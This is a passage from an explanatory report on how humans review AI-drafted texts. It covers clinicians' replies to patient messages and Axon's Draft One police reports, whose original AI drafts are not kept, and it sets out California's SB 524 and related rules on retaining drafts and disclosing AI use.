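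The drafts did not clearly save time. Garcia and colleagues found no change in the time clinicians spent reading messages or writing replies, although they reported a lower workload and less exhaustion. Tai-Seale and colleagues examined 10,679 replies and found that physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, took about as long to reply and sent longer messages. They may have spent longer reading because they checked the drafts carefully, or just because there was more text.

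*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same findings across 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. Use in the live pilots was low, clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts, and time savings were inconsistent.

The outcomes that Hu and colleagues list for the live studies don't include a count of draft errors that reached patients. Such errors would be worth counting, because when Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 answer 100 invented messages from cancer patients, about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. Among the live studies, Hong and colleagues had the records best suited to such a count. For 42 messages, they had the draft, the clinician's decision whether to use it and the final reply, which they used to compare automatic quality scores with human judgement. With so few messages, even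 a full audit would have found only a few serious errors.

### How much a clinician would have to change

A team at Dartmouth estimated editing without observing any. For Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, the starting point was a clinician's reply and a separately generated AI draft for the same message. A language model then searched the draft for the content of each sentence the clinician had written. Content in both texts is a match. Anything only in the clinician's reply is an expected addition, and anything only in the draft is an expected deletion. The two main measures are:

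- precision = matches ÷ (matches + expected deletions)
- recall = matches ÷ (matches + expected additions)

On 300 real patient messages, three small models that a hospital could run itself averaged 7% precision and 26% recall. That is slightly worse than if a clinician wrote three sentences, the AI wrote ten, and one of them matched, which would give 10% precision and 33% recall. The drafts did better when the researchers compared only general themes, such as reassurance or a treatment plan. Often they addressed the right kind of topic but said something different about it.

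For the main results, the clinicians wrote replies specifically for the study, following a list of themes that a good reply might cover. A separate test in an appendix used 300 replies that 196 clinicians had already sent to patients. In both cases, the clinician's text served as the correct answer.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* concludes that physicians may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own. The method can't establish this, though it may be true. A clinician editing a draft may keep a sentence she would never have written, whether harmless or harmful, so the expected deletion doesn't happen. Dartmouth leaves measuring real editing time to future work.

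Tim Burdick, a physician and co-author, guesses that drafts will bring a substantial benefit only once physicians edit less than 30% of the content. The Northwestern results give some reason to doubt a fixed threshold. Radiologists there changed far more of the drafts for other X-rays than for chest X-rays, yet the researchers found no evidence of a difference in time saved. However, correcting a report may be easier than correcting a letter to a patient.

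One of Dartmouth's examples shows how a second text could help. A 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI's reply suggested the medication might require a change in diet, while a physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

But a comparison interface would have trouble drawing attention to the physician's question. With a precision of 7%, about 93% of the draft's content has no match in the clinician's reply, so the software would mark nearly everything. X-ray reports are easier to compare because they describe the same image and often follow a standard order. For patient messages, the interface would have to rely mostly on ranking the differences.

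### The police draft that disappears

Police departments usually cannot compare the AI's draft with the report an officer approved. Axon, a maker of police body cameras, sells Draft One, which uses a version of ChatGPT to draft a police report from the cameras' audio. It does not analyse the video. The draft contains bracketed gaps for the officer to fill in or delete. After editing, the officer signs a statement that she has reviewed the text and made the necessary corrections, then copies the report into the department's records. The original draft disappears when she closes the window.

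The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, investigated Axon's product in July 2025. It quotes an Axon product manager as saying in a recorded discussion that "we don't store the original draft and that's by design", because Axon didn't want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and for attorneys' offices. EFF opposes police use of the product, but this description comes from Axon itself.

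EFF's main criticism is that nobody can tell afterwards whether the AI or the officer wrote a given passage. An officer could blame the software for a lie, and a department can't find out whether its officers correct the drafts or merely approve them. The logs record that an officer requested a draft, signed the statement or changed the settings, but not what the officer edited in the draft.

Some departments can't list the reports that began as AI drafts. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that these reports were not searchable. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because it requires a disclosure in the text and could search for the product's name. When the police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to identify their AI-written reports, an Axon representative replied that the company tracked them internally and exported the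 data.

Axon defends Draft One as following existing practice. The company told Ars Technica, for *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, that police have long kept only the final, approved report, and that an officer must edit, review and approve every report. Another Axon manager compared the drafts to the versions an officer might write in a word processor, which police don't have to save either.

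Treating an AI draft like an officer's own early draft is reasonable if the only question is who is responsible for the final text. It works less well for finding out how errors arise, because officers write their own early drafts, whereas Draft One generates text that the officer is supposed to review and correct. If the AI draft is gone, a false statement in the final report could be an AI error the officer missed or the officer's own mistake.

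An auditor could still find some errors by comparing the final report with the camera footage. She might also run the audio through Draft One again, but the new draft could differ from the one the officer saw, because the software may have changed and language models can produce different outputs from the same input.

Draft One has guardrails to deter officers from submitting drafts they haven't read. Axon told the Frederick police that a bug had allowed officers to get around them at least three times. As a safeguard, software could insert an obviously false sentence and record whether it is still there when the officer submits the report. The department would then know how often officers miss such sentences, even without a stored draft. That rate would probably understate how often they miss real mistakes, because an absurd sentence is much easier to notice than a plausible mistake about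 who said what.

Some prosecutors do not rely on officers to review AI-assisted reports. For example, the prosecuting attorney's office in King County, Washington, refuses police narratives written with AI assistance, according to EFF.

### What California now requires

California has since made departments keep the missing draft. Its governor signed SB 524 in October 2025, and according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Law Enforcement Agencies and Artificial Intelligence (SB 524)*, it took effect on 1 January 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*, applies to any official police report written fully or partly by AI. Its main requirements are:

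- The report must name the AI program and state that AI wrote it fully or in part.
- The officer must sign to confirm that she reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct.
- The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report.
- The agency must also keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any video or audio footage used.

The law defines the first draft as the initial text produced solely by AI, so a department can't meet the requirement by saving a version the officer has already corrected. The draft does not count as the officer's statement. Otherwise, a defence lawyer might use an AI error that the officer had removed as evidence that she had changed her story.

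Together, these records would allow a much better audit than an edit log alone. The first draft and the official report show what changed, and the footage helps an auditor judge which version is right. She could then sort the remaining errors into those the officer missed and those the officer introduced. Footage doesn't capture everything an officer sees, so she would have to leave some disagreements open.

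SB 524 does not require such an audit or a record of each edit. BillTrack50 summarises an earlier version of the bill, whose audit trail covered more than the report's creator and the footage. Under the enacted law, a department could keep only the first draft and the final report. If a supervisor also changed the text, those two documents would not show who made which correction.

The signature is weaker evidence than the stored draft because an officer can sign sincerely after missing an error. Like the attestation at Northwestern, it does make the reviewer responsible and may encourage her to read more carefully.

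Draft One could not comply with the law as originally designed. After the signing, EFF said that Axon could change the product, officers could save the first drafts themselves, or departments could stop using it. Automatic storage would be much better for research than relying on officers to save drafts. Officers who remember to save every draft may also be the most careful in checking their reports, so an audit of the saved drafts could underestimate the miss rate.

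Utah acted before California with SB 180, a bill that EFF described as requiring disclosure when AI has generated a police report. Disclosure lets defence lawyers and researchers find those reports, as it did in Palm Beach County, but they need the first draft to see what the officer corrected.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems and refers to automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Once the Act's rules for these systems apply, providers will have to supply them in a form that lets the people overseeing them stay aware of this tendency and disregard or override the output. The article sets no maximum miss rate, and the Pakistani trial with AI-trained physicians suggests that awareness alone may not lower that rate much.
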